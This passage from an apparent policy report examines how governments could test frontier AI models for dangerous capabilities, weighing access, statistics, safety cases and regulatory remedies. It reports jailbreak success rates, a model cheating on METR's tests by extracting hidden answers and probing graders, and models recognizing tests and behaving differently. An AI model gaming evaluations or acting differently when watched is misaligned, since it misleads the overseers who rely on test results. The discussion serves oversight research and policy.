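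Perplexity is promising as a general ranking. A regulator would have to keep the test text secret and adjust for how each developer divides text into tokens, but both are manageable. Specialized models are harder to handle, because a small model trained almost entirely on virology papers might predict ordinary text badly and still be unusually useful to someone making a pathogen. Perplexity therefore couldn't replace tests for particular dangers.

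A combination would probably work best. Congress could keep 10²⁶ operations as the threshold for the heaviest duties, require a short screening test above 10²⁵, and let officials designate any model with worrying results, subject to a right of appeal. By Epoch's count, the screening test would have applied to about 18 models. At three days per model, one team would have needed about 54 days to test them all. Specialized models below 10²⁵ would still have to be covered another way, such as by designation based on a credible outside report.

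### Who should do the testing

No existing organization has everything a tester needs. The national laboratories have the classified information, the developers have the models, and CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, has the agreements that bring the two together.

| Tester | Expertise | Classified knowledge | Independence | Staff and money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy Department laboratories | Weapons science and large-scale computing | Extensive | Separate from developers, but under a cabinet secretary | Established staff; no new money in S. 2938 |
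| CAISI | Testing AI models | Little of its own | Separate from developers, but exposed to political pressure | $10 million a year |
| Private body | Varies | Only through cleared staff | Depends on who pays and who controls access | Usually fees from developers |
| Developer | Knows its own model best | Only through cleared staff | None | By far the most |
| New agency | Would have to recruit it | Would have to obtain it | Could be strong if the law protected its leaders | Starts from nothing |

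CAISI's budget is about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. If a specialist costs $400,000 a year with benefits and overhead (an invented but plausible figure), $10 million pays for 25 specialists and leaves nothing for computers. The June draft would have authorized $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, enough for 250 specialists on the same assumption. It would also have let CAISI charge fees and pay critical experts more than the normal federal scale. Congress would still have to appropriate the money, because an authorization only permits spending.

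The FRONTIER Act contains none of this. It doesn't mention CAISI, authorizes no money for testing, and sets registration fees that cover only the cost of registration. The Under Secretary would mostly supervise private assessors. That may be a reasonable division of labor, but it still requires people in government who know enough to tell good assessors from bad ones.

CAISI also has a weak legal position because Congress has never formally authorized it, as FedScoop noted in *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Administrations have renamed it twice, most recently as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026, and the next resigned after a few months. The head of its parent institute has been running it as acting director.

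According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), two former government officials said in November that the White House had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics feared that the administration might alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and perhaps more money. The account relies on anonymous sources, but CAISI has no permanent head and no statute, so it would find it hard to resist pressure from any administration. Congress could give the director a fixed term and require an unclassified summary of every completed test.

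Moving the work to the Energy Department would do more to solve the problem of classified knowledge than the problem of independence, because the energy secretary also answers to the president. The department's laboratories also have other work. Under the June draft, they would have joined a shared testing program with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent, and would normally have been entitled to reimbursement. A poorly funded program would therefore get little of their time.

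Developers can test earlier and more cheaply than anyone else, and they know how to get the best performance from their models. But they lose money when a bad result delays a release. CSIS cites a 2025 Future of Life Institute index in which only three of seven companies reported substantive tests for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism. Independent firms could do some of this testing, but the Associated Press reported that the largest companies can limit these firms' access and do without their evaluations.

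State lawmakers have repeatedly met opposition to compulsory outside evaluation. New York and California both considered requiring it and then dropped the requirement, while Illinois kept it in the law it recently approved. A federal scheme to license assessors would go further by giving them a legal right to see the evidence.

A new agency would be attractive if Congress had no deadline. It could have its own budget and a bipartisan board whose members serve fixed terms. But it would compete with CAISI, the laboratories and the companies for the same few specialists, and would probably spend its first year hiring.

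Dividing the work by subject is the better course for now. CAISI could lead and do most of the cyber and general tests, while the laboratories handled nuclear, chemical and biological questions that need classified knowledge. Developers would run the routine tests and hand over complete records, and government testers would repeat a sample. Logan Koepke of the nonprofit Upturn asked the Associated Press what role government testing plays when companies are also building their own evaluation systems and hiring outsiders. Repeating a sample is one useful role, because a developer that doesn't know which tests officials will repeat has a reason to report all of them honestly.

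### What testers can learn from each kind of access

Suppose testers try 40 chemistry tasks that could help someone make a weapon, and Heron gives them useful help on three through the public interface, which any customer can use. This proves that customers can get dangerous help, whatever Larkfield says. But it doesn't show whether Heron was unable to do the other 37 tasks or refused to.

Testers can tell a lack of ability from the effect of safeguards if Larkfield provides a version of Heron without refusals or other safeguards. If this version helps with 31 tasks, the safeguards are blocking dangerous help on 28. Officials would then know that a successful attack on those safeguards would matter a great deal. From the public result alone, they could have concluded that Heron was bad at chemistry.

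Testers who have the model's weights can retrain it. Two days of extra training might raise its score from 31 to 36, and the higher score would be a better estimate of what a thief could do with a stolen copy. Testers can also search the model's internal workings for signs that it recognizes a test and behaves differently.

Holding the weights also lets testers keep their questions secret. If an Energy Department scientist sent a classified question about a nuclear weapon to Larkfield's ordinary servers, the question itself could reveal secrets about the weapon. Running Heron on a government computer avoids this, but the department then has to guard its copy of the weights and provide enough hardware to run the model. A reasonable compromise might be to test Heron at Larkfield's site, on secure computers that the company's staff couldn't monitor during the test.

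Training records can show whether the 40 tasks, or close copies of them, were in Heron's training data. If they were, a high score might reflect memory more than skill. The records can also show how many operations the training took, and so whether the law covers the model. Without them, a tester has to take the developer's word for both.

For agents, which are models that carry out tasks in many steps, testers also need a log of every action. Sayash Kapoor, an incoming professor at the University of California, Berkeley, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. Older methods check only whether it made the right booking, but the log might show that it also made a serious mistake along the way.

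Automated question sets can run in hours, but a 45-day study of whether a model helps beginners would not fit in the voluntary 30-day window under the 2026 executive order. A developer may also keep changing the model during testing. If Larkfield hands over Heron on day 1 and finishes training it on day 20, the early results come from a version the company won't release. Testers would at least need to repeat the most important tests on the final version.

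S. 2938 gives testers by far the strongest rights, since its disclosure duty covers both the weights and the training data. However, it doesn't set a minimum time for testing before release. The FRONTIER Act gives an IVO timely access to records, staff and systems but doesn't specifically mention weights. Limits on an IVO must be "narrowly tailored". The yearly auditor gets similar access, but the developer can forbid it to take notes and make it read documents on the premises.

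Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department could read the IVO's full report and supporting materials and order an extra assessment. But no provision expressly lets government scientists run the model, so CAISI would still depend on voluntary agreements for that access. If an IVO missed something, Commerce might not be able to check for itself.

The bill requires an IVO to describe in its report any important limits on its access. Every tester should do the same, because a tester who finds no dangerous help after a week with the public interface has shown much less than one who finds none after a month with the weights.

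### What CAISI does now

By June 2026, CAISI had agreements with five developers to evaluate models before release. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had joined OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta was not among the five that CSIS listed.

CAISI has had more freedom to test models whose weights are public. In September 2025, it published a comparison of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with leading American ones. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, a way of getting around a model's refusals, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. In another test, agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task. CAISI needed no agreement with DeepSeek, since anyone can download the weights. The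 refusal figures understate the difference in practice, because anyone who downloads the model can also train the refusals away.

CAISI has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August 2026 members of Congress began asking why. The White House has a voluntary framework for testing advanced models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, 2026). The framework was still secret in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). It makes sense to keep the test questions secret, but if the whole method is secret, outside experts can't tell whether a good result came from a safe model or a weak test.

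NIST has started a separate program, the AI Technology Evaluation, which uses exclusive data to grade models in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Fresh data matters because a model may have already learned the answers to a familiar test.

The same concern shaped DualChem, a chemistry test released in October 2026. Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers, built it in partnership with CAISI. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the test has 600 questions about chemistry that could serve good or bad purposes. Experts selected the questions, and Scale kept the data private so that models couldn't train on it. Scale then tested about 30 frontier models, which were generally about 50 percent accurate. The best reached roughly 67 percent.

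The models usually answered even when they recognized that a question might have a harmful use. The researchers had expected more refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, but didn't find them. This is useful evidence about safeguards that would be hard to get from a test made up only of obviously criminal requests. It is weaker evidence about how much the models help a beginner. A model might answer 400 questions correctly and still leave out the practical step that a beginner can't work out alone, or explain it so badly that the beginner gets it wrong. To measure how much a model helps, CAISI would have to give the same safe laboratory task to people with and without it and compare their results.

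## Judging what test results show

In the chemistry example, Heron gave useful help with 31 of 40 tasks without its safeguards and with three through the public interface. An official can't tell from these numbers alone whether Heron is too dangerous to release. The official has to work out what Heron can do outside the test and how much of that ability people can use despite the safeguards. The official then has to judge how likely someone is to misuse Heron (or how likely Heron is to fail unprompted) and how much harm would follow.

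| Step | What an official needs to know | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| From score to real ability | Whether Heron can do the task outside the test | Fresh questions, a serious effort to draw out its ability, trials with people |
| From ability to what users can get | How often a determined user defeats the safeguards | Attacks by skilled testers, monitoring records |
| From there to misuse or failure | How many people would try, what else they would need, how often Heron errs in ordinary work | Intelligence and police work, incident reports |
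| From misuse or failure to harm | How bad one success would be | Studies of past attacks and accidents, and of the defenses in place |

Laboratory tests mainly help with the first two steps. In an invented example, ten people a year try to make a chemical weapon with Heron's help. Each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding alone and a 3 in 1,000 chance with Heron's full help. The safeguards block that help for nine users in ten, so Heron adds 10 × 0.1 × 0.002 = 0.002 expected attacks a year. If each attack would kill 200 people, that is 0.4 expected deaths a year.

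More testing could show more precisely how often the safeguards hold. But if the number of people trying could be anywhere from one to 100, the estimate still ranges from 0.04 to 4 deaths a year, and no test of Heron will narrow that range. If an official writes out each step separately, readers can at least see which step the finding depends on.

### What a clean result proves

Developers often report that a model did nothing forbidden in testing. If the model misbehaves with probability p on each trial, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on p is the value at which that chance is only 5 percent. For 300 trials, the bound is just under 1 percent, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.049. Dividing 3 by the number of trials approximates the bound, so testers need about 30,000 clean trials to lower it to 1 in 10,000.

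At ten million uses a day, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean 1,000 failures a day. The total also depends on what counts as a failure, as *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) shows. Testers could count only harmful answers, also count every failure to refuse, or count gibberish as well.

The arithmetic also assumes that the trials are independent. If the 300 prompts are really ten questions, each reworded 30 times, and Heron responds the same way to every rewording of a question, the testers have something closer to ten trials. The upper bound is then 26 percent. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that correlated questions are common in tests of language models, and that the usual formula for error bars is unreliable for small tests. When there are no failures, that formula gives a margin of error of zero, even though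 300 trials can't prove that a model never fails. The paper recommends other standard methods that handle small samples properly.

Another way to judge a clean result is to ask how far it should change someone's mind. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates this for a benchmark of 520 prompts. Suppose an official thinks a model's rate of harmful answers is equally likely to be 1 percent or 0.5 percent. If all 520 answers are harmless, the official should lower the probability of the higher rate from 50 percent to about 7 percent. A result with one harmful answer would also favor the lower rate, because the higher rate predicts about five.

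The same clean result provides almost no evidence about rarer harms. If the two possible rates are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, the official's probability falls only from 50 percent to about 44 percent. So a benchmark of ordinary size can be good evidence about common failures, but officials mostly need other kinds of evidence about rare and catastrophic ones.

Skilled attackers can supply some of this evidence. Kaur calculates that if an attack defeats 90 percent of weakly protected models and 10 percent of well-protected ones, one failed attempt gives officials as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts would if the two kinds of model failed on 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000 prompts. A failed attempt provides very little evidence if the attack defeats 90 percent of weak models and 85 percent of strong ones. Testers who report that their attack failed should therefore also report how it does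 against models known to be well protected. Such a report would be hard to write, because someone first has to establish which models those are.

What a clean test record shows about an agent depends on what happens after a failed attempt. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a dangerous task with four steps. Testers start the agent at the beginning of each step ten times, and it fails all 40 times. The paper then calculates how many attempts at single steps the agent could make in the real world before its chance of finishing the whole task might exceed 1 percent, at 97.5 percent confidence. The result is at least 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the start, but 10 if it keeps its progress.

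A network intruder that keeps the passwords it steals is closer to the second case. The calculation also assumes that no real attempt is more likely to succeed than the tested ones, whatever the agent has done before. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues point out that their audit can't check this assumption, and an agent that learns from its mistakes would violate it.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes a method that partly avoids the need for huge samples. The method scores how close each query comes to producing the forbidden behavior, even when the behavior doesn't occur, and uses the trend in those scores to forecast failures across many more queries. A regulator could use such a forecast to decide where to test further, but it would be a weak basis for a certificate because testers may not have thought to sample the queries that matter most.

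### Ten runs against a simulated network

A success can be much easier to interpret. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a 32-step attack against a simulated corporate network. The attack runs from scouting the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and that no earlier model had ever finished it. Across all ten attempts, the model completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

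One genuine success shows that a model can do something, but ten runs are far too few to show how often it will succeed. Mythos Preview's 3 successes in 10 runs give a 95 percent confidence interval of about 7 to 65 percent, so officials could not tell whether a rule for models with a success rate above 50 percent would cover it. Narrowing the margin to about ten percentage points either way would take roughly 100 runs.

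AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports a later test in which a newer version of the same model succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, for an interval of about 26 to 88 percent. The two versions' intervals overlap widely, even though the observed success rate doubled. If both versions had the same true success rate, two sets of ten runs with nine successes in total would differ by three or more successes about 37 percent of the time.

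A second simulated network, built around industrial equipment, provided better evidence of improvement. The first version never completed that attack, while the newer one succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. The smallest differences deserve no weight. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported two successes in ten for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the first network, and AISI's later post reported three.

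Even a low success rate may be enough for an attacker who can try again. At 30 percent per attempt, the chance of at least one success in five independent attempts is 83 percent. At 7 percent, the bottom of the interval, it is still about 30 percent. This assumes that a failed attempt doesn't alert anyone, as in AISI's simulation, where the network had no active defenders and setting off alarms did not count against the model. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

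An official could fairly cite these results in a finding about small businesses with poor security. A finding about banks or power companies would need tests against live defenses, and AISI says it is developing such tests.

### One model, three time horizons

How testers score a run can matter more than how many runs they do. The nonprofit METR measures a model's "time horizon" on software tasks. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that a 50 percent time horizon of ten hours means the model succeeds half the time at tasks that take a person ten hours. It doesn't mean the model can work for ten hours.

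In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it cheating more often than any other public model tested with the same setup. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. In others, it hid code in its interim submissions to reveal the tests it would have to pass.

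| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

If a law required a special review of any model with a time horizon above 24 hours, Sol would not need one under METR's usual method but would under the other two. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for an employer who wants to know what work Sol can do as instructed, but less sense for an official worried about hacking, since finding and exploiting a flaw in a test environment is itself a kind of hacking. A legal threshold would need to specify how to score such attempts, and officials would still benefit from asking for all three numbers.

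METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol fell short of OpenAI's "Critical" level for AI self-improvement, based on other test scores OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This judgment is sensible, but it depends partly on numbers from the company METR was evaluating.

OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, though OpenAI could legally have blocked any that relied on confidential information. METR warned the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

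### From test scores to a laboratory bench

The gap between the information a model can provide and what a beginner can do with it is especially important for biological weapons. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this question. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either leading AI models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). In 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

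The main measure was whether participants finished the three central tasks. Four people with AI did (5.2 percent), compared with five without it (6.6 percent). In the AI group, 69 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent in the other group, but a difference that large could have arisen by chance. The AI group also got further through almost all of the intermediate stages. The researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

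The trial was too small for its main result to prove that AI doesn't help novices. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it, but so few people succeeded in either group that a trial of this size had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The trial is better evidence against a very large effect, at least for the AI models of mid-2025 and users with four hours of training. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching. The models' safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous exchanges) were switched off, so they don't explain the modest result. However, the trial left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, and it simplified some of the tasks.

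Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case, since newer models and more practiced users could do better. A regulator in late 2026 could cite the trial to show that strong scores on biology questions don't translate directly into laboratory success, but it would be a mistake to clear a 2026 model based on the trial.

### Why a model may do better or worse in a test than in use

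Weak elicitation, meaning too little effort to draw out a model's full ability, makes the model look less capable than it is. Testers may give it too little computing time, poor tools or clumsy instructions. AISI limits each attempt in its time-horizon measurements to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time, and it acknowledges that the models can do more than these results show. Without the limit, the models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. In tests on simulated networks, AISI allowed 100 million tokens, and scores were still rising at that limit.

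A score that is still climbing when the testers stop is a lower bound on ability. If Larkfield wants to claim that Heron can't do something, it should report how much time, money and skill its testers used and whether adding more was still raising the score. Testers also have to decide whether they are measuring what a typical beginner gets out of a model or what a determined expert could. In the laboratory trial, which tested ordinary users, 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image for the models to look at, but neither uploading more images nor using the models more was linked to success at growing cells.

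If a model has already seen test questions in training, its scores can overstate both its abilities and its safety. A model that has learned to refuse the published questions may still answer the same requests when they are reworded. According to Kaur, a safety test is useful only if passing it reflects something more general than having learned to pass. Testers can check this by writing new questions of the same kind and difficulty. If Heron refuses 98 percent of the published questions and 80 percent of the new ones, the 80 percent figure is the better guide to how it will respond to customers.

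A model may also recognize that it is being tested and behave differently. It can do this without planning to, since training may reward good behavior in situations that look like tests. Suppose Heron recognizes 270 of 300 trials as tests and behaves well in all 270. The testers can learn how it behaves when it sees no sign of a test only from the other 30. If it behaves well in those too, the upper bound on its failure rate in such situations is nearly 10 percent instead of 1 percent, and running more trials that it recognizes as tests won't lower that bound.

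METR found that Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. METR could see this because OpenAI gave it access to the model's raw chain of thought, the working text a model produces before answering. METR was reassured that Sol's misbehavior was so easy to see, since OpenAI would probably have noticed anything worse. It might worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less, because that model could have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks ordinary testing before release can't show whether this has happened, because finding out requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

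This makes it risky to rely on a simple rule such as "fewer incidents means a safer model". According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, OpenAI's own training guidelines recommend tracking whether models recognize tests and setting levels at which a developer must stop. They also recommend hiding a model's reasoning from the automated graders that score it in training, so that the model doesn't learn to tidy up its reasoning for them. A regulator could ask for the same figures on test recognition alongside every clean result.

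### How often an alarm is true

Even a good test gives many false alarms when what it tests for is rare. Suppose 5 percent of models are dangerous, and a test is right 90 percent of the time for dangerous and harmless models alike. Out of 1,000 models, 50 are dangerous, and the test flags 45 of them. It also flags 95 of the 950 harmless ones, so only about a third of the 140 alarms are correct.

The test clears 860 models, five of which are dangerous. Passing therefore lowers the chance that a given model is dangerous from 1 in 20 to about 1 in 170, but an official responsible for all 860 would still have those five in circulation.

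Retesting the 140 flagged models with a second method that is also right 90 percent of the time would raise the share of true alarms from about a third to about four fifths. About 50 models would fail again, and about 40 of those would be dangerous. But the second method has to make different mistakes from the first, because running the same flawed questions again would flag mostly the same harmless models.

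The 5 percent figure is the least reliable number in this calculation, because nobody has a count of dangerous models to base it on. If the true figure were 30 percent, about four fifths of the alarms after the first test would be true. Officials could reasonably start from a higher figure for a model more capable than one already known to be dangerous, and from a lower one for a small model built for a harmless purpose. They should write the figure down before seeing the result, because they may be tempted to adjust it afterwards.

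A one-in-three chance of a catastrophe may justify a short delay, depending on the delay's downsides. A permanent ban would be hard to defend on those odds when a second test could settle much of the doubt.

### Who should have to prove what

After 300 clean trials, nobody has shown that Heron is dangerous, but Larkfield hasn't shown that Heron's failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 either. On the same evidence, Heron goes on sale if the law makes the government prove danger, but stays off the market if the law makes Larkfield prove that Heron meets that limit.

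The federal proposals differ on who carries the burden of proof. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would carry it, because the Commerce Secretary would have to find an imminent catastrophic risk before issuing an emergency order. The Senate negotiators' idea of letting the Secretary demand proof of reasonable steps would put more of the burden on the developer. The question mostly doesn't arise under S. 2938, because no test result under it would stop a release.

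The main arguments for putting the burden of proof on developers concern their knowledge and their financial incentives. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) notes that developers employ many of the leading safety researchers and are best placed to invent new safety practices, but that competition will probably push them to invest too little in safety. Together, these points suggest that developers should produce the evidence and someone else should judge it.

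Some developers accept part of this, at least in principle. OpenAI proposed in November 2026 that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. On the same day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for laws requiring risk assessments, independent testing and oversight, according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*. Large companies can afford to meet such requirements more easily than smaller rivals, so their support doesn't show whether the burden is fair.

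The main objection is that nobody can prove a general-purpose model safe. Its users will ask it for things no tester has imagined, and 30,000 clean trials are not feasible when each trial is an eight-week laboratory course. A law that simply required proof of safety would either ban every model or leave officials to decide case by case what to accept. Developers can meet a requirement only if it specifies a harm, a limit and a degree of confidence.

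A sensible compromise would split the burden of proof between testers and developers. Government or independent testers would have to show that a model can do something dangerous with its safeguards off, which a few successful runs can establish. The developer would then have to show that its safeguards are adequate for the planned use. Makers of harmless models would not have to prove that their models lack dangerous abilities. But testers could miss a dangerous model if they fail to draw out its abilities, so they would need enough access and time to test it thoroughly.

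OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats the GPT-5.6 models as highly capable in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, and states that OpenAI's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the associated risks". An official can accept the first claim without much inquiry, since a company gains little by exaggerating the danger of its own product. The official would need separate evidence for the second, such as how long expert attackers took to defeat the safeguards and what they then obtained from the model.

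### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. Developers of other hazardous systems have used them for decades, and they have become a popular idea in AI since 2024. They appeal to regulators because they require a developer to explain how its test results support a conclusion, rather than only submit scores.

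Larkfield's safety case might start with the claim that offering Heron through its website won't materially raise the chance of a chemical attack. The argument for this has to rest on safeguards, because Heron's score of 31 out of 40 tasks rules out claiming that it can't give useful help. Larkfield might claim that Heron refuses most dangerous requests, that a monitoring system catches most of the rest, and that staff close an account before its owner can assemble a working plan. It would also have to claim that nobody can steal the weights, because a thief could run Heron without these protections.

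Writing the argument out shows how much the safeguards depend on each other. If the refusals and the monitor each miss one dangerous request in ten, only 1 in 100 gets past both, provided they fail independently. If the same trick, such as spreading a request over many innocent-looking questions, gets past both, the true rate could be close to 1 in 10. A reviewer who saw only the two test scores might never ask about this, while a good safety case would have to support the assumption of independence with evidence.

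Feakins and colleagues think that most published work on safety cases for AI uses the term but omits much of the method. In other industries, engineers start the safety case when design begins and keep it up to date until the system is retired. Most of the AI safety cases they reviewed start when the model is finished, and the argument for safety is that testers haven't found a problem. They compare this to judging an aircraft safe because it didn't crash in its test flights. They also criticize one published example for citing evidence that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack without explaining how the evidence supports that claim.

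A badly made safety case may be worse than none. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for documents that merely confirm what a company had already decided. They also cite a critic, Greenblatt, who thinks that writing safety cases harms developers' thinking and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. A company writing a case for its own product has a strong incentive to look only for supporting evidence. A regulator could reduce this risk by requiring the company to list the strongest evidence against each claim and to state what result would make it withdraw that claim.

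OpenAI now uses safety cases, and its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. The paper calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and concedes that making them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power will be difficult, because new behavior emerges at each level of capability. Its guidelines cover only that kind of training, not the release decisions that most of the federal bills address.

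OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes separate evaluations of models and safeguards in research, internal use and public release, with a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. OpenAI also admits that the Hugging Face attack showed the danger of relying on sandboxes alone. A safety case written in June that treated the sandbox as sufficient would have been wrong by mid-July, even if its test results looked good.

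Most of the reviewers work for OpenAI. Under the September guidelines, several senior managers would examine each safety case, and any one of them could veto the training run, according to IT之家's Chinese-language report *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The managers in charge of the run would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. Individual vetoes protect against rushed decisions, and a company gives something up by granting them. But everyone who holds one works for a company that loses money when a run stops, so a regulator relying on the safety case would need at least one reviewer from outside the company.

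## Matching each risk to a regulatory response

Suppose an official accepts Larkfield's test results, which show that Heron can help with 31 of 40 chemistry tasks without safeguards and that the safeguards block most of that help. The government's response could range from making Larkfield publish the results to taking over the company. The choice should depend on what would go wrong without a rule and whether the rule would prevent it.

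### Ten responses, from disclosure to public ownership

The table runs roughly from the lightest burden on the developer to the heaviest.

| Response | Failure it corrects | What officials need to know first |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The developer knows of a danger that customers and the public can't see | That readers could act on the information, and that it wouldn't mainly help attackers |
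| Incident reporting | Companies and officials don't learn from each other's accidents | Which events count, and who would notice them |
| Liability | The developer keeps the profit while other people bear the harm | That victims could trace the harm and the company could pay |
| Audit | The developer doesn't keep its own promises | That keeping them would reduce the risk |
| Certification | Buyers and officials can't tell a safe system from an unsafe one | A standard that separates the two |
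| Release permit | The harm would be too large or too fast to correct after release | A test that separates acceptable models from unacceptable ones |
| Restricted access | A few users or abilities account for most of the danger | Which ones, and how to check users' identities |
| Suspension | A model already in use has become dangerous | That the danger is present, and that stopping the model would reduce it |
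| Prohibition | No safeguard makes the activity acceptable | How to recognize the banned activity |
| Public ownership | No private owner has enough reason to control the danger | That the government would control it better |

The order is approximate. A court judgment can bankrupt a company that could easily afford an audit. Limiting one of Heron's abilities to approved laboratories might also cost Larkfield less than waiting three months for a permit for the whole model.

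Even disclosure can increase risk. If Larkfield published the 31 tasks, would-be attackers would learn which model to choose and what to ask it. Disclosure works better for facts that customers can use, such as how often Heron deletes files without permission.

Stricter regulatory responses generally need better evidence, because mistakes do more harm. An unnecessary incident report wastes a few hours of a company's time, while wrongly banning a model takes it away from everyone who was using it well. Congress could therefore require incident reports before there is agreement on how dangerous frontier models are.

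Public ownership needs the most evidence, because officials would have to show that the government would run an AI company more safely than a closely regulated private owner would. Blaze Media's *Bern notice* expresses doubt that Washington can even regulate AI well, citing the Postal Service's $9 billion loss in the 2025 fiscal year and Amtrak's $598.4 million operating loss. The government runs both businesses, so these examples are more relevant to nationalization than to regulation, but financial losses are weak evidence about safety in either case.

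### Fitting the remedy to the failure

Stephen Breyer, then a Harvard law professor and later a Supreme Court justice, argued in *Analyzing Regulatory Failure* (1979) that legislators should identify what is going wrong in a market and then choose a tool suited to that problem. He called a poor fit between the two a mismatch.

Airlines were one of Breyer's main examples of regulation that didn't fit the problem. For four decades, the federal government set fares and decided which airlines could fly which routes. Such controls are a remedy for monopoly, but airlines could compete, so the controls mostly kept fares high. Congress began to remove them in 1978 and kept the safety rules, which dealt with a different problem. Breyer also wanted legislators to try less restrictive tools, such as disclosure and taxes, before detailed regulation. By his reasoning, if the problem is that AI companies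 hide bad test results, Congress should try requiring them to publish the results before it considers requiring a license.

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, compared two of the tools. Under liability, a company pays for harm after causing it, while safety regulation makes the company take precautions beforehand. Shavell argued that liability has the advantage when companies understand their risks better than regulators do, and that it usually costs less to run because courts act only after harm occurs. He thought regulation has the advantage when a company couldn't pay for all the harm it might cause, or when it would probably escape a lawsuit, for example because nobody could trace the harm to it. He concluded that governments should often use both.

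The ability to pay matters most for catastrophes. Suppose Larkfield has $20 billion in assets, and Heron has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $200 billion in damage. A safeguard costing $50 million a year would halve that chance, preventing $100 million in harm a year on average. But Larkfield can't lose more than it owns, so the safeguard would save the company only $10 million a year. If Larkfield considered only its own finances, it wouldn't buy the safeguard, even if it was certain to lose in court after a disaster.

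Neel Guha, Christie Lawrence and colleagues applied Breyer's idea to AI in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024). They examined disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing, and warned that a single scheme can't deliver safety, fairness, privacy and accuracy at once, because these goals sometimes conflict. They also thought licensing could protect the largest companies from competition, and that reforming laws that aren't specific to AI would sometimes do more good.

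### Choosing the least burdensome response that works

An official could apply these ideas systematically by assessing how severe, reversible, and probable each risk is, how good the evidence for it is, and who can prevent it.

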